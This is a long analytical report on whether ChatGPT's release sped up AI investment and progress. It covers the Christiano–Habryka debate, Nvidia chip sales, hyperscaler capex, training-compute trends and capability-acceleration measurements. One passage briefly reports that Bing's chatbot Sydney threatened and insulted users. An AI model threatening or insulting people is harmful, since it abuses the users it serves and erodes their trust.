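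The long wait for a model 100 times larger than GPT-3 is weak evidence that companies passed up something they could have built, because chips and engineering were real obstacles. The wait for a model ten times larger is better evidence, since it would have cost about $100 million, a thousandth of the figure in Jones's calculation. PaLM came close after 22 months, but no rival of OpenAI published a model that large until Google released PaLM 2 in May 2023, at 24 times GPT-3's compute. An affordable scale-up can wait two or three years after a clear technical result if the people who control the budget remain unconvinced. OpenAI was already convinced, and it had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, before ChatGPT persuaded others.

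## ChatGPT and the dispute over its effect

Most of the people who controlled large budgets were unmoved by GPT-3 for two years, but they responded within weeks to ChatGPT, which ran on an improved version of the same model. How much this changed later AI is still disputed. The best-known attempt to quantify the effect is an argument between two people in the comments on a January 2023 blog post.

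### GPT-4 was already trained

The largest visible capability jump of early 2023 was GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a safety document published with the model, says GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That was three months before ChatGPT came out, so money that ChatGPT attracted can't have paid for the training run.

OpenAI kept adjusting GPT-4 after August and, according to the system card, used data from ChatGPT to make the new model invent fewer facts. On two internal tests of this, GPT-4 scored 19 and 29 percentage points higher than OpenAI's latest GPT-3.5 model. The ChatGPT data may have helped, but most of the improvement may come from GPT-4 being a stronger model, and the card doesn't separate the two effects.

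OpenAI had been planning around GPT-4 all year. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reprints the fullest early account, a *New York Times* column by Kevin Roose. Roose's sources said the company meant to release GPT-4 in early 2023, along with a few chatbots that would let people try it. In mid-November 2022, its executives changed their minds. Some feared a rival would release a chatbot first, and they thought an early release would bring in useful feedback. They gave staff two weeks to update an older, unreleased chatbot, and ChatGPT came out thirteen days later.

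OpenAI had nearly dropped ChatGPT. Kahn (2023), in *The inside story of ChatGPT*, writes that a team started building it in early 2022, but test users didn't know what to talk to it about. OpenAI then tried to make expert chatbots for particular professions, but it lacked the right data and returned to the general one almost as a last resort. Greg Brockman, the company's president, admitted he hadn't known whether it would work. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said he would have expected about a tenth of the excitement.

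Even OpenAI didn't expect the reaction, so other companies were hardly preparing for it. Their plans from before 30 November therefore show fairly well what they would have done without ChatGPT.

### Old plans and new ones

| Date | Event | Under way before ChatGPT? |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Microsoft and OpenAI hold advanced talks about new funding | Yes |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | – |
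| 21 December 2022 | The press reports a "code red" at Google | No |
| 23 January 2023 | Microsoft announces its new investment in OpenAI | Yes, but perhaps on other terms |
| 6–7 February 2023 | Google announces its chatbot Bard, and Microsoft a new version of its search engine Bing | Partly |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 | Yes |
| April 2023 | Google merges DeepMind with Google Brain | Probably not |

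Microsoft's investment of up to $10 billion, often cited as a result of ChatGPT, has the longest history of anything in the table. Microsoft had already put $1 billion into OpenAI in 2019 and $2 billion in 2021, according to Quartz (2026), which covered the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. An internal email from April 2022, seven months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, was also evidence at the trial. It showed that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was afraid of being overtaken by OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM.’*

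The talks also began before ChatGPT's release. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly in advanced talks to raise funding from Microsoft* (2022) appeared on 21 October. On 10 January, Fortune (2023) reported that the companies had been discussing the deal for months and that documents sent to investors gave the end of 2022 as the target for closing it. *It's raining money for ChatGPT company OpenAI* (Bass, 2023) reported the official announcement two weeks later. OpenAI needed the money in any case. The documents Kahn saw projected expenses of about $545 million for 2022 and revenue of less than $30 million.

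ChatGPT may still have made the deal bigger or the price higher. In October the size of the investment was unclear, and OpenAI's last known valuation was nearly $20 billion, from a share sale in 2021. By January, Semafor's *Microsoft eyes $10 billion bet on ChatGPT* was reporting an investment of $10 billion at a valuation of $29 billion. The valuation had therefore risen by about $9 billion since 2021, and some of that increase must reflect GPT-4 and OpenAI's popular image generator, DALL-E 2. But Kahn reports that investors wanted far more shares than were on sale, so the price was probably lower than they would have paid after seeing ChatGPT. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes Microsoft planning documents that set a target of about seven times the money invested, but they date from early 2023, too late to show what Microsoft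 expected in October.

ChatGPT's effect on Google is much clearer. Three weeks after the release, the *New York Times* reported that Google's management had declared a "code red". According to the web history Neuron Makers, chief executive Sundar Pichai reassigned teams across the company, and founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin came back to review its AI plans. KubeDojo's *The Product Shock* dates the announcement of Bard to 6 February, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release.

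Ten weeks is too short to train a frontier model from scratch, but Google already had a conversational model, LaMDA, which it had been unwilling to offer to the public. The first change was therefore in Google's willingness to release a model. ChatGPT "probably pushed others to deployment", according to an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a policy-research organisation. The merger of Google's two laboratories is more likely to have affected capability, because it combined their people and chips on one project, Gemini. But the largest Gemini model, announced in December 2023, had an estimated training compute close to the trend of fourfold yearly growth from GPT-3.

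According to Roose, the Chinese search company Baidu was also preparing a chatbot for March 2023, and Anthropic was in talks to raise $300 million. Anthropic already existed before ChatGPT, but Musk founded xAI in 2023, and it later carried out the largest training run for which Epoch AI has given an estimate. Musk might well have started a rival laboratory without ChatGPT, though. Quartz reports that he testified that Microsoft's $10 billion investment settled his view of OpenAI, and the companies were already negotiating it in October, before ChatGPT's release.

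The sharpest break is in chip sales. Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then grew about 70% a year, according to Epoch AI. At 70% a year, a fourfold rise takes 2.6 years, so the 2023 sales came about 1.6 years early by the measure used for AlexNet. Higher prices probably explain part of the rise. GPT-4 also came out in 2023, and annual sales figures can't separate its effect from ChatGPT's.

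### The argument over $10 billion

In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*, published two days after Microsoft's announcement, Christiano (2023) defended work he had done at OpenAI from 2017 until the start of 2021. He had helped develop *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a method OpenAI used for ChatGPT. People rank a model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind more likely. Some people worried about the dangers of AI thought Christiano had helped make AI profitable too soon. He replied that RLHF had mattered little to profits so far, and guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

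Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He estimated that ChatGPT alone had led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, because it had started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. He attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as its only substantial difference from GPT-3.

Christiano instead attributed ChatGPT's success to how badly people had underestimated language models. ChatGPT was free, easy to use and made for conversation, so millions of people discovered their mistake at once. He thought they would have discovered it eventually anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out. He therefore didn't think one could count the $10 billion as investment that would otherwise not have happened. He wrote that it would be more reasonable to ask how much investment had been brought forward, and by how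 long.

He also argued that Habryka assigned credit too generously. Many other things had affected investment in AI, including the existence of OpenAI, decisions by Google's leaders, the surprising success of the transformer design and how OpenAI released GPT-3. If each received credit on the same scale, the effects would add up to far more than the actual variation in investment.

Habryka answered with a calculation that put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 billion to $500 billion. He thought this total varied by about half from year to year, depending on the market and on which products took off, and that products accounted for about half of the variation, or $50 billion to $125 billion. ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of that, which seemed about right to him for the most successful AI product of recent years.

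Much of the disagreement then turned out to be about how to define investment. Christiano hadn't realised that Habryka was using such a broad definition. An extra $10 billion on a base of $200 billion to $500 billion is an increase of 2% to 5%, which Christiano said he would probably accept.

He also corrected his own argument about adding up. What must add up to 100% is the variance, the square of the typical swing, and not the swings themselves. When *N* independent causes each move investment up or down by an amount *e*, the typical swing in the total is

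*e* × √*N*,

because some causes push up while others push down. With *e* at $10 billion, a hundred causes produce a typical swing of $100 billion. Under Christiano's first version of the rule, a swing of that size would have had room for only ten.

Habryka acknowledged that he had made the same mistake. If products typically move investment by $50 billion to $125 billion, squaring his figures means that a product with a $10 billion effect explains between 0.6% and 4% of the variance, not 8% to 20%. ChatGPT could therefore have had a $10 billion effect without being nearly as exceptional as both of them had assumed.

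The corrected rule still needs the causes to be independent, and the causes of the 2023 surge were not. Suppose Google will spend an extra $10 billion only if language models work well and the public has shown that it likes chatbots. Removing either condition would eliminate the extra spending, so each condition caused the full $10 billion, and the two effects sum to $20 billion although spending rose by only $10 billion. A total that exceeds the actual change is therefore not always a sign of a mistake, but it does show that one can't treat the individual figures as shares of a whole.

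### From dollars to weeks

The two roughly agreed about the added investment but disagreed about its effect. Christiano guessed that a lasting 2–5% increase in investment would bring artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across intellectual work, forward by one to two weeks. If the increase lasted only a year, he expected less than a week. He estimated the total effect of the ChatGPT release at one to four weeks.

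Habryka estimated eight to sixteen weeks. He thought the money ChatGPT attracted would go more directly towards general AI than most AI investment did, so he counted each dollar as three to five times as effective. He also saw a small chance that the race between Microsoft and Google would make a huge difference. Multiplying Christiano's one to two weeks by three to five gives three to ten weeks, so the multiplier explains most of the gap between the two estimates and the risk of a race explains the rest.

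Neither man claimed much precision. Both called their figures guesses, and a good deal of information has come out since.

Habryka's total was almost certainly too high. He allowed about $100 billion for start-ups and other new organisations, but AI start-ups raised $55.6 billion in 2023, according to Tech Brew. He allowed another $100 billion to $400 billion for companies such as Google and Microsoft. Another commenter considered a case in which four large companies each invested $50 billion and spent two dollars on equipment for every dollar on salaries. At $300,000 per salary, each company would have to employ about 55,000 people on AI, out of an entire workforce of around 100,000 to 200,000. The commenter suggested about $50 billion for all the large companies together.

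With these lower figures, the total is around $105 billion, so $10 billion is an increase of nearly 10%. By Christiano's own conversion, that increase would amount to about four weeks if it lasted. The smaller total therefore moves his estimate towards Habryka's, although he had accepted the $10 billion only as a small part of a very large sum.

The $10 billion figure may also have been too low. Nvidia was already selling several billion dollars' worth of data-centre products a quarter in late 2022, so a fourfold rise in its AI sales added well over $10 billion at this one supplier. But that increase includes the response to GPT-4 and other events in 2023, and only the part that would not have happened without ChatGPT counts as its effect.

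In early February, Habryka raised his estimate of ChatGPT's impact by half after the bank UBS estimated that the chatbot had reached 100 million monthly users in two months. This evidence was weaker than it looked, because the number came from SimilarWeb, a company that infers web traffic partly from browser extensions. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered Roose's figure of 30 million more reliable because it came from people who had seen OpenAI's own numbers. Habryka was still right about the scale of demand even if the UBS figure was wrong, since 30 million users was extraordinary and language models went on to gain hundreds of millions.

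His multiplier is harder to defend for the surge as a whole, because many of the new chips went to uses other than frontier models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 10% to 15% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025, and a smaller share a year earlier. The multiplier fits Microsoft's $10 billion much better, since that money went to a laboratory whose stated goal was general AI. It may also fit Google's merged laboratory.

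Spending growth since 2023 gives another way to convert between dollars and weeks. Growth of 70% a year is about 1% a week, so a company that spends 2–5% more than it otherwise would is about two to five weeks ahead of its own schedule, and a lead of eight to sixteen weeks means spending 8–18% more. By 2026, AI capex was approaching $1 trillion a year, so a one-week lead amounted to roughly $10 billion a year, the sum that Christiano and Habryka had argued about. A dollar figure for ChatGPT's effect therefore means little without a year and an assumption about how long the effect lasts.

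### Would GPT-4 have set off the same response?

OpenAI's plan suggests that without the rushed release, the public would have received GPT-4 and some chatbots in early 2023. GPT-4 came out 104 days, or about 15 weeks, after ChatGPT, and there is no sign that ChatGPT's success changed GPT-4's schedule much. If GPT-4 would have set off the same response, ChatGPT made the surge happen about 15 weeks earlier.

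Christiano's range of one to four weeks is 7–27% of that interval, and Habryka's is 54–108%. The top of Habryka's range is possible only if practically all progress waited for the response to ChatGPT, but OpenAI and DeepMind were already training large models and had money to continue. Karnofsky's two models of investment show that spending might have caught up quickly once GPT-4 appeared. If GPT-4 would have worked as a substitute for ChatGPT, the lower half of the combined range is more plausible than the upper half.

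The substitute may have arrived even sooner. Microsoft announced its new Bing on 7 February, just under ten weeks after ChatGPT, and later confirmed that Bing had run on GPT-4 from the start. But Microsoft might have waited longer if it had not seen from ChatGPT that people wanted to talk to a chatbot, so this date is less useful evidence than OpenAI's plan from before the release.

GPT-4 might not have had the same effect. GPT-3 was also a good language model, and it had not caused a rush. Roose mentions that Meta's chatbot BlenderBot flopped in 2022 and that Meta withdrew Galactica, another language model, after three days. When OpenAI released GPT-4, it offered the model in ChatGPT only to people who paid $20 a month. Without the free chatbot's success, a paid one might have had a much smaller audience, and Google might have become alarmed months later than it did.

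Habryka saw Bing as evidence that a good model was not enough to make a commercially useful product. Bing's chatbot, which called itself Sydney, soon began threatening and insulting users. From what outsiders could tell, Microsoft had tuned it to imitate examples, without the RLHF that OpenAI used, and Habryka thought the result was commercially useless. Others replied that Microsoft had probably done the imitation training badly, since earlier models tuned that way had behaved better. Habryka also noted that Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, was the only frontier laboratory besides OpenAI with its own RLHF system.

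If Habryka was right, few companies could have produced a chatbot that the public would accept, and ChatGPT had fewer substitutes than Christiano thought. But this affects the timing less than it may seem, because GPT-4 had also gone through RLHF and OpenAI was going to release it within months. The argument matters more for a world in which OpenAI had never developed RLHF than for one in which it held ChatGPT back until spring.

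Without ChatGPT, the AI products already on the market would probably not have caused the investment surge. In 2022 people were using image generators such as DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, and start-ups selling writing tools based on language models were raising money at billion-dollar valuations. These products had made investors more receptive, but none led Google to reorganise its laboratories, perhaps because an image generator doesn't compete with a search engine.

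### Later estimates

Few people have since tried to estimate ChatGPT's effect, and those who have did not use better methods. In mid-2023 Karnofsky's correspondent estimated that Anthropic's existence had brought advanced AI forward by three to five months, mainly because competition from Anthropic had led OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. Roose's account supports part of this, since fear of rivals did hurry ChatGPT, but it doesn't support the claim about GPT-4, which came out roughly when OpenAI had planned. Even if OpenAI had held ChatGPT until GPT-4 was released, ChatGPT would have come out only about three and a half months later. An estimate of up to five months can therefore be right only if the effects grow over time or GPT-4 itself was early.

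Before releasing GPT-4, OpenAI recruited forecasters with good records in prediction contests and asked them how the timing of the release, the publicity around it and the way OpenAI sold it would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that waiting another six months and launching more quietly than with GPT-3 would each reduce what OpenAI called "acceleration risk". The GPT-4 system card doesn't say by how much, and it describes the method as experimental.

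It does add that recent releases had shown that keeping quiet has limited effect when people can easily try a new ability. ChatGPT is presumably the main example. OpenAI introduced it as a free "research preview", with a technical blog post, and expected little attention. More than a million people used it within five days. A company that wants to avoid setting off an investment surge therefore can't rely on modest publicity, although it can still decide when to release a system and who gets access.

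The estimates in weeks also leave out effects that could offset the speedup. Karnofsky pointed out that ChatGPT drew policymakers' attention earlier, which could bring forward rules that slow AI down. Christiano argued that holding language models back would have created an overhang, with companies later scaling up faster from a lower level of spending. He thought this would cancel most of the benefit of a delay. Epoch AI expects the growth in laboratories' compute to slow within a few years unless spending on chips and data centres accelerates dramatically. If spending reaches such a limit, a surge that began 15 weeks early will mostly have reached it 15 weeks early, and a later surge could then close much of the gap.

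## Spending and computing power before and after each demonstration

If a demonstration sets off an investment surge, spending on chips and data centres should start growing faster soon afterwards, and the training compute of the largest models should do the same a year or more later. Growth in chip sales and capital spending did speed up after ChatGPT's release. The training compute of the largest models was already growing several-fold a year, and there is no clear sign that it grew faster after any of the demonstrations.

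### AlexNet and AlphaGo

Training compute grew faster after 2010, with no clear break at AlexNet. But Sevilla and colleagues had little data for dating the change, with only seven systems from 2010 and 2011 and 19 from the nearly six decades before that.

Counts of the weights in each network show no break in 2012 either. Sevilla and colleagues cite an earlier dataset in which the number of weights doubled every 18 to 24 months from 2000 to 2021. One possible reason is that image-recognition networks all learned from the same fixed set of photographs, which limited how large a network was worth training. The counts are also a poor guide to spending. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, had fewer weights than AlexNet but took nearly 100,000 times as much training compute. The only clear break is in language models, whose weight counts began doubling every 4 to 8 months at some point between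 2016 and 2018. Google published the transformer design in that period, which excited researchers, but few other people noticed.

AlphaGo seems at first to mark a sharper change. Sevilla and colleagues identified a separate group of very large models from late 2015, whose training compute doubled every 9 to 10 months, while that of ordinary models kept doubling every 5 to 6 months. On the fitted lines, the large models used about 1,300 times as much compute as ordinary ones at the start but only about 30 times as much by 2022, so their lead shrank from about five years of ordinary growth to about two and a half. This is consistent with pull-forward, in which a few rich companies jump ahead and the rest of the field gradually closes the gap.

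However, the group may not be real, because Sevilla and colleagues picked its 16 members by judgement and only afterwards set a threshold to justify the choice. The highest points in any scattered data will look like a separate group if someone picks them out. The slower doubling could also be noise, as the researchers acknowledge. Even if the group is real, it begins with AlphaGo itself, so the match against Lee Sedol can't have caused the initial jump.

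Epoch AI later used three times as much data, running to May 2024, to compare a steady growth rate with one that changed at some date. Its scoring penalised the more complicated formula. Among notable models in general, neither formula was reliably better. Among frontier models, the formula with a change scored better in all 1,000 random resamples of the data, but the change was a slowdown in about 2018.

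| Frontier models included | Yearly growth, 2010 to May 2024 | Yearly growth after the break |
|---|---|---|
| All | 5.3-fold | 3.3-fold |
| All except AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero | 5.3-fold | 4.2-fold |

These two later versions of AlphaGo used so much compute, mostly to simulate games, that including them makes growth look faster before 2018 and slower afterwards. Leaving them out changes a five-year projection by a factor of more than three, because growth of 4.2 times a year multiplies compute by about 1,300 over five years, while growth of 3.3 times a year multiplies it by about 390. Epoch AI prefers to leave them out because they are unusual examples of modern AI. With or without them, growth was slower in the years after AlphaGo's victory, whereas a lasting surge in training budgets should have made it faster.

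Epoch AI's tentative explanation is that the early 2010s had an overhang, meaning that experiments were small compared with the computers available. Researchers could therefore scale up quickly once they saw that deep learning worked. Scaling beyond about 10²² FLOP required large dedicated clusters and better chips. If this is right, the fastest growth came from using computing power that was already available, and less of it was left unused by the time of later demonstrations.

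### GPT-3 and ChatGPT

The computing power used to train the largest language models began growing more slowly at about the time of GPT-3. Epoch AI dates the change to June 2020, with a range from April 2019 to December 2021. It estimates that growth was about fivefold a year afterwards, compared with about tenfold a year for the whole period from 2017 to 2024. Language models had started far below the largest game-playing systems, so developers could at first scale them up quickly by moving compute from one kind of AI to another. By 2020 language models had caught up, and further growth required larger budgets.

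The same data are nearly useless for judging whether growth changed after ChatGPT's release. Training compute for notable models grew 4.4-fold a year from February 2022 to May 2024, but the range is 1.5-fold to 11.8-fold, wide enough to include both a collapse in growth and a boom. For language models, steady growth scored better than an Epoch AI fit with a sudden break in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, followed by 71-fold yearly growth. That fit is too uncertain to support any conclusion, since the range for the date runs from January 2018 to November 2023 and the range for the growth rate from about 4-fold to nearly 10,000-fold.

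Training compute grew about 4.5-fold a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4, before the surge, and about 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. If Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is off by up to a factor of two in either direction, the second rate could be between 2.9-fold and 5.3-fold.

This is rough, but it rules out a large acceleration up to mid-2025. If growth had doubled to ninefold per year after GPT-4, the largest model of July 2025 would have used about seven times as much compute as Grok 4. Much less is known about later models because the leading developers now disclose little. Epoch AI also looked for an acceleration at Google DeepMind, where ChatGPT had caused alarm, but found no decisive evidence of one. Gemini Ultra fitted the trend for Google's largest models, whose compute had grown fivefold per year since 2012.

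### Chip sales

Sales of Nvidia's AI chips changed much more visibly. The figures below are sums of Epoch AI's estimates for each type of chip. They measure computing power in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same power.

| Quarter | Chips, thousands | Computing power, thousands of H100 equivalents | Estimated cost, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q2 2022 | 226 | 71 | 2.7 |
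| Q3 2022 | 221 | 74 | 2.7 |
| Q4 2022 | 174 | 77 | 2.5 |
| Q1 2023 | 152 | 92 | 2.7 |
| Q2 2023 | 274 | 212 | 5.8 |
| Q3 2023 | 400 | 343 | 9.2 |
| Q4 2023 | 466 | 450 | 11.4 |

Quarterly spending was flat through 2022 and the first months of 2023, then more than quadrupled by the end of 2023. The timing fits the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 well, but a good part of the rise in computing power would have happened anyway. Nvidia began selling the H100, which is about three times as powerful as its predecessor, the A100, in the third quarter of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Between the last quarter of 2022 and the last quarter of 2023, the number of chips bought rose 2.7-fold and the average computing power per chip rose 2.2-fold, which together account for the 5.8-fold increase in computing power added. If buyers had kept buying 174,000 chips a quarter and only switched to the H100,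 the computing power they added each quarter would still have doubled. Some buyers may also have delayed purchases in late 2022 to wait for the H100, which would exaggerate the jump.

Across all chipmakers, computing power added per quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI. A sixfold increase would have taken about two years at the later pace, so the 2023 surge put the industry about a year ahead of where that pace would have taken it.

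### Capital spending

Data on capital spending go back several years before ChatGPT. The totals come from *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, a chart by the asset manager Vanguard. (Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest cloud data centres.) The last column projects spending at the average growth rate of 2020–2022, 28% a year.

| Year | Capex, $ billion | Change | At the 2020–2022 pace, $ billion |
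|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 97 | – | – |
| 2021 | 131 | +35% | – |
| 2022 | 159 | +21% | – |
| 2023 | 154 | −3% | 204 |
| 2024 | 241 | +56% | 261 |
| 2025 | 416 | +73% | 334 |

The companies spent $811 billion from 2023 to 2025, close to the $798 billion they would have spent if spending had kept growing at the old pace. On this baseline, the surge after ChatGPT only made up for a weak 2023. If spending would otherwise have stayed at its 2022 level, the surge added $334 billion. Neither baseline is very believable. The growth of 2020–2022 came during the pandemic and included a lot besides AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon's cloud division has accounted for only 44% of the company's capex over ten years. In the third quarter of 2026 it accounted for about 65%. A flat total can therefore hide a large shift towards AI, as it probably did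 in 2023.

Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4's release* estimates that capital spending grew 72% a year, with a range of 66% to 78%, and reached nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025. The figures include Oracle and new finance leases, which are long leases that work much like purchases. Epoch AI fitted the growth rate only to data from the second quarter of 2023 onwards, so it cannot show whether anything changed at ChatGPT's release.

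Spending has since risen far above the old pace, which would have brought it to about $430 billion in 2026. According to Fitzgerald, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, and expect to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. The money left over after these purchases fell by 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the latest four quarters, and was negative in the third quarter at every company except Microsoft. Further growth at this rate will have to be funded by borrowing or much higher revenue.

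### Did the new money only keep the trend going?

Capital spending grew faster after ChatGPT's release, but the computing power used in the largest training runs did not. One explanation is that training runs had become so expensive that companies had to spend much more just to keep them growing at the same rate.

The cost of the largest training runs makes this plausible. GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million to train, and Cottier and colleagues found that costs grew 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, the largest run would cost about $600 million by July 2025, more than OpenAI expected to spend on everything in 2022. OpenAI could not have kept up with that growth without outside money.

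OpenAI was already negotiating with Microsoft before ChatGPT came out, and Google could have paid for a $600 million training run from its existing budget. Experiments and failed attempts make the full cost of a model several times higher, but one or two companies could probably still have kept the trend going until 2025 without the surge. So there is good evidence that the new money did not steepen the trend, but weaker evidence that the trend would have broken without it. The surge was more clearly needed to support several frontier developers at once and to serve hundreds of millions of users.

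The laboratories' total computing has grown about as fast as their largest training runs. OpenAI's data centres drew 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts this to about 100,000, 400,000 and 1.7 million H100 equivalents, or fourfold growth a year. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that compute spending has grown threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and more than that in the third quarter alone. These series begin in 2023, so they don't allow a comparison with the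 years before ChatGPT.

OpenAI has sustained fourfold annual growth in computing power partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, since the total stock only tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives the example of two laboratories that together start with 20% of the stock and keep growing a third faster than the total. They would double their share in two and a half years and hold about 80% after five. From then on, fourfold growth would require capital spending to more than double every year, even with better chips. If spending kept growing at the recent rate of 70% a year, their computing power would grow more slowly.

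### From commitment to trained model

ChatGPT's effect on training compute is hard to measure, partly because new spending takes a long time to show up in published models. Nvidia's sales began to rise sharply in the second quarter of 2023. If installing the chips took one or two quarters and training and testing a model took several more months, the new chips could have had little effect on models published before 2024. Epoch AI's main analysis of training compute ended in May 2024, so it covers only a few months in which a large effect could have appeared.

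Data centres take longer to deliver than chips. Meta has agreed to pay 20% of the $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, but Fitzgerald reports that it will not start leasing the Louisiana site until 2029 or the Texas site until 2028. About 35% of Google's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 went on data centres, and the rest on servers and networking equipment. Some capex also secures future leases and power contracts, as Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out. Delays can occur even when a company has the money. Microsoft lowered its planned capex for 2026 by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

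The largest sums in the news are commitments to spend money years from now. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share filing lists about $895 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and spread over about two decades. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has purchase commitments of $924 billion. Adding such figures to this year's spending would greatly exaggerate how much computing the companies have.

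A laboratory can get computing power quickly by renting chips that are already running. Anthropic agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for all of one data centre, with about 300,000 H100 equivalents, and part of another. Epoch AI says the price may include a large premium. The deal gives Anthropic chips sooner but doesn't add to the world's supply, because xAI can no longer use them. An investment surge can therefore increase one laboratory's computing power within months, but the industry as a whole has to wait for new chips to be made and data centres to be built.

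### What a dollar buys in a shortage

When suppliers can't increase production, extra spending mostly raises prices. Suppose memory makers can supply enough for only ten million AI chips a year, however much buyers pay. If buyers increase their budgets by 50%, they pay 50% more for the same ten million chips. Spending would surge, but no laboratory could train a larger model unless another gave up some of its chips.

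AI chips have been in roughly this position. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the bottlenecks in 2025 were high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory next to the processor, and advanced packaging, which joins the two, rather than the processors themselves. Techzine's *Quarterly results* reports that Samsung, a leading memory maker, has reached a record margin of 72% and expects the shortage of AI memory to get worse in 2027. So a large part of what buyers pay for memory is now profit for the seller.

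In April 2026, Microsoft planned to invest about $190 billion that year, of which about $25 billion was due to higher component prices, according to Stocktwits' *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics*. Without the price increases, the same equipment would have cost about $165 billion, so they raised the bill by about 15%. If the other large companies faced a similar increase over the past year, the 84% growth in their third-quarter spending was about 60% after adjusting for higher prices. The hourly price of renting an AI chip rose more, and was up about 30% by May 2026. Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in the third quarter, paying what it described as "significantly more" than under its multi-year contracts.

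A company that finishes a data centre before it has enough electricity has also spent the money without getting the computing power. The record for power capacity at a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That growth, about 2.3-fold a year, is much slower than the growth of the largest training runs, so developers have to get more computing from each watt, train for longer or spread a run over several sites.

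Spending can also understate growth in computing power. In 2023, estimated spending on Nvidia's chips rose 4.6-fold while the computing power it bought rose 5.8-fold, because the H100 provided more computing power per dollar. Epoch AI assumed a fixed price for each type of chip, so this comparison leaves out any markups buyers paid during the rush. High prices may also eventually increase supply by giving memory makers the money and a reason to build factories. Those factories will take years to build, so much of the computing power that today's spending makes possible may arrive long after the money is spent.

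## The faster capability gains since 2024

Capability began to rise faster in 2024 on the two measures that researchers use most, although the training compute of the largest models did not grow faster after ChatGPT's release.

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, into a single score. Its scale is arbitrary. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130, and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Epoch AI found that the top score rose about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year after that.

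METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, it estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in programming, and then gives a model the same tasks. It fits the curve

*p* = 1 / [1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*],

where *p* is the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person time *t*, and *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. The time horizon is *h*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that the best model's horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates it grows about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold a year.

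### Testing for a real change of pace

Adding another bend to a curve can make it fit past data better, so Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared curves by how well they predicted data they had not been fitted to. The researchers fitted eight curves to the scores of only the early models, predicted the scores of models from the next six months, and recorded the errors. They then added the next model to the data and repeated the process until no models were left. The curves ranged from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date. One of them used separate straight lines for reasoning models and all other models.

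They did this for the ECI, the logarithm of the time horizon, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. To put different mathematics tests on one scale, they gave each model an ability *θ* and each question a difficulty *b* and a sharpness *a*, chosen so that the model's chance of a correct answer is

1 / [1 + e^(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))].

On every measure except WeirdML, curves that speed up predicted better than a single straight line, and the two separate lines did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The result held when the researchers filled in the days between record-setting models, so it doesn't come from companies releasing models more often. The study is good evidence that progress sped up, but much weaker evidence that it did so at a particular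 moment, because several smooth curves predicted nearly as well as the two lines.

A single straight line fit the WeirdML data best. On this benchmark, a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training has not focused on such conditions. Only about a year of the data predates reasoning models, so a real change in pace could also have gone unnoticed.

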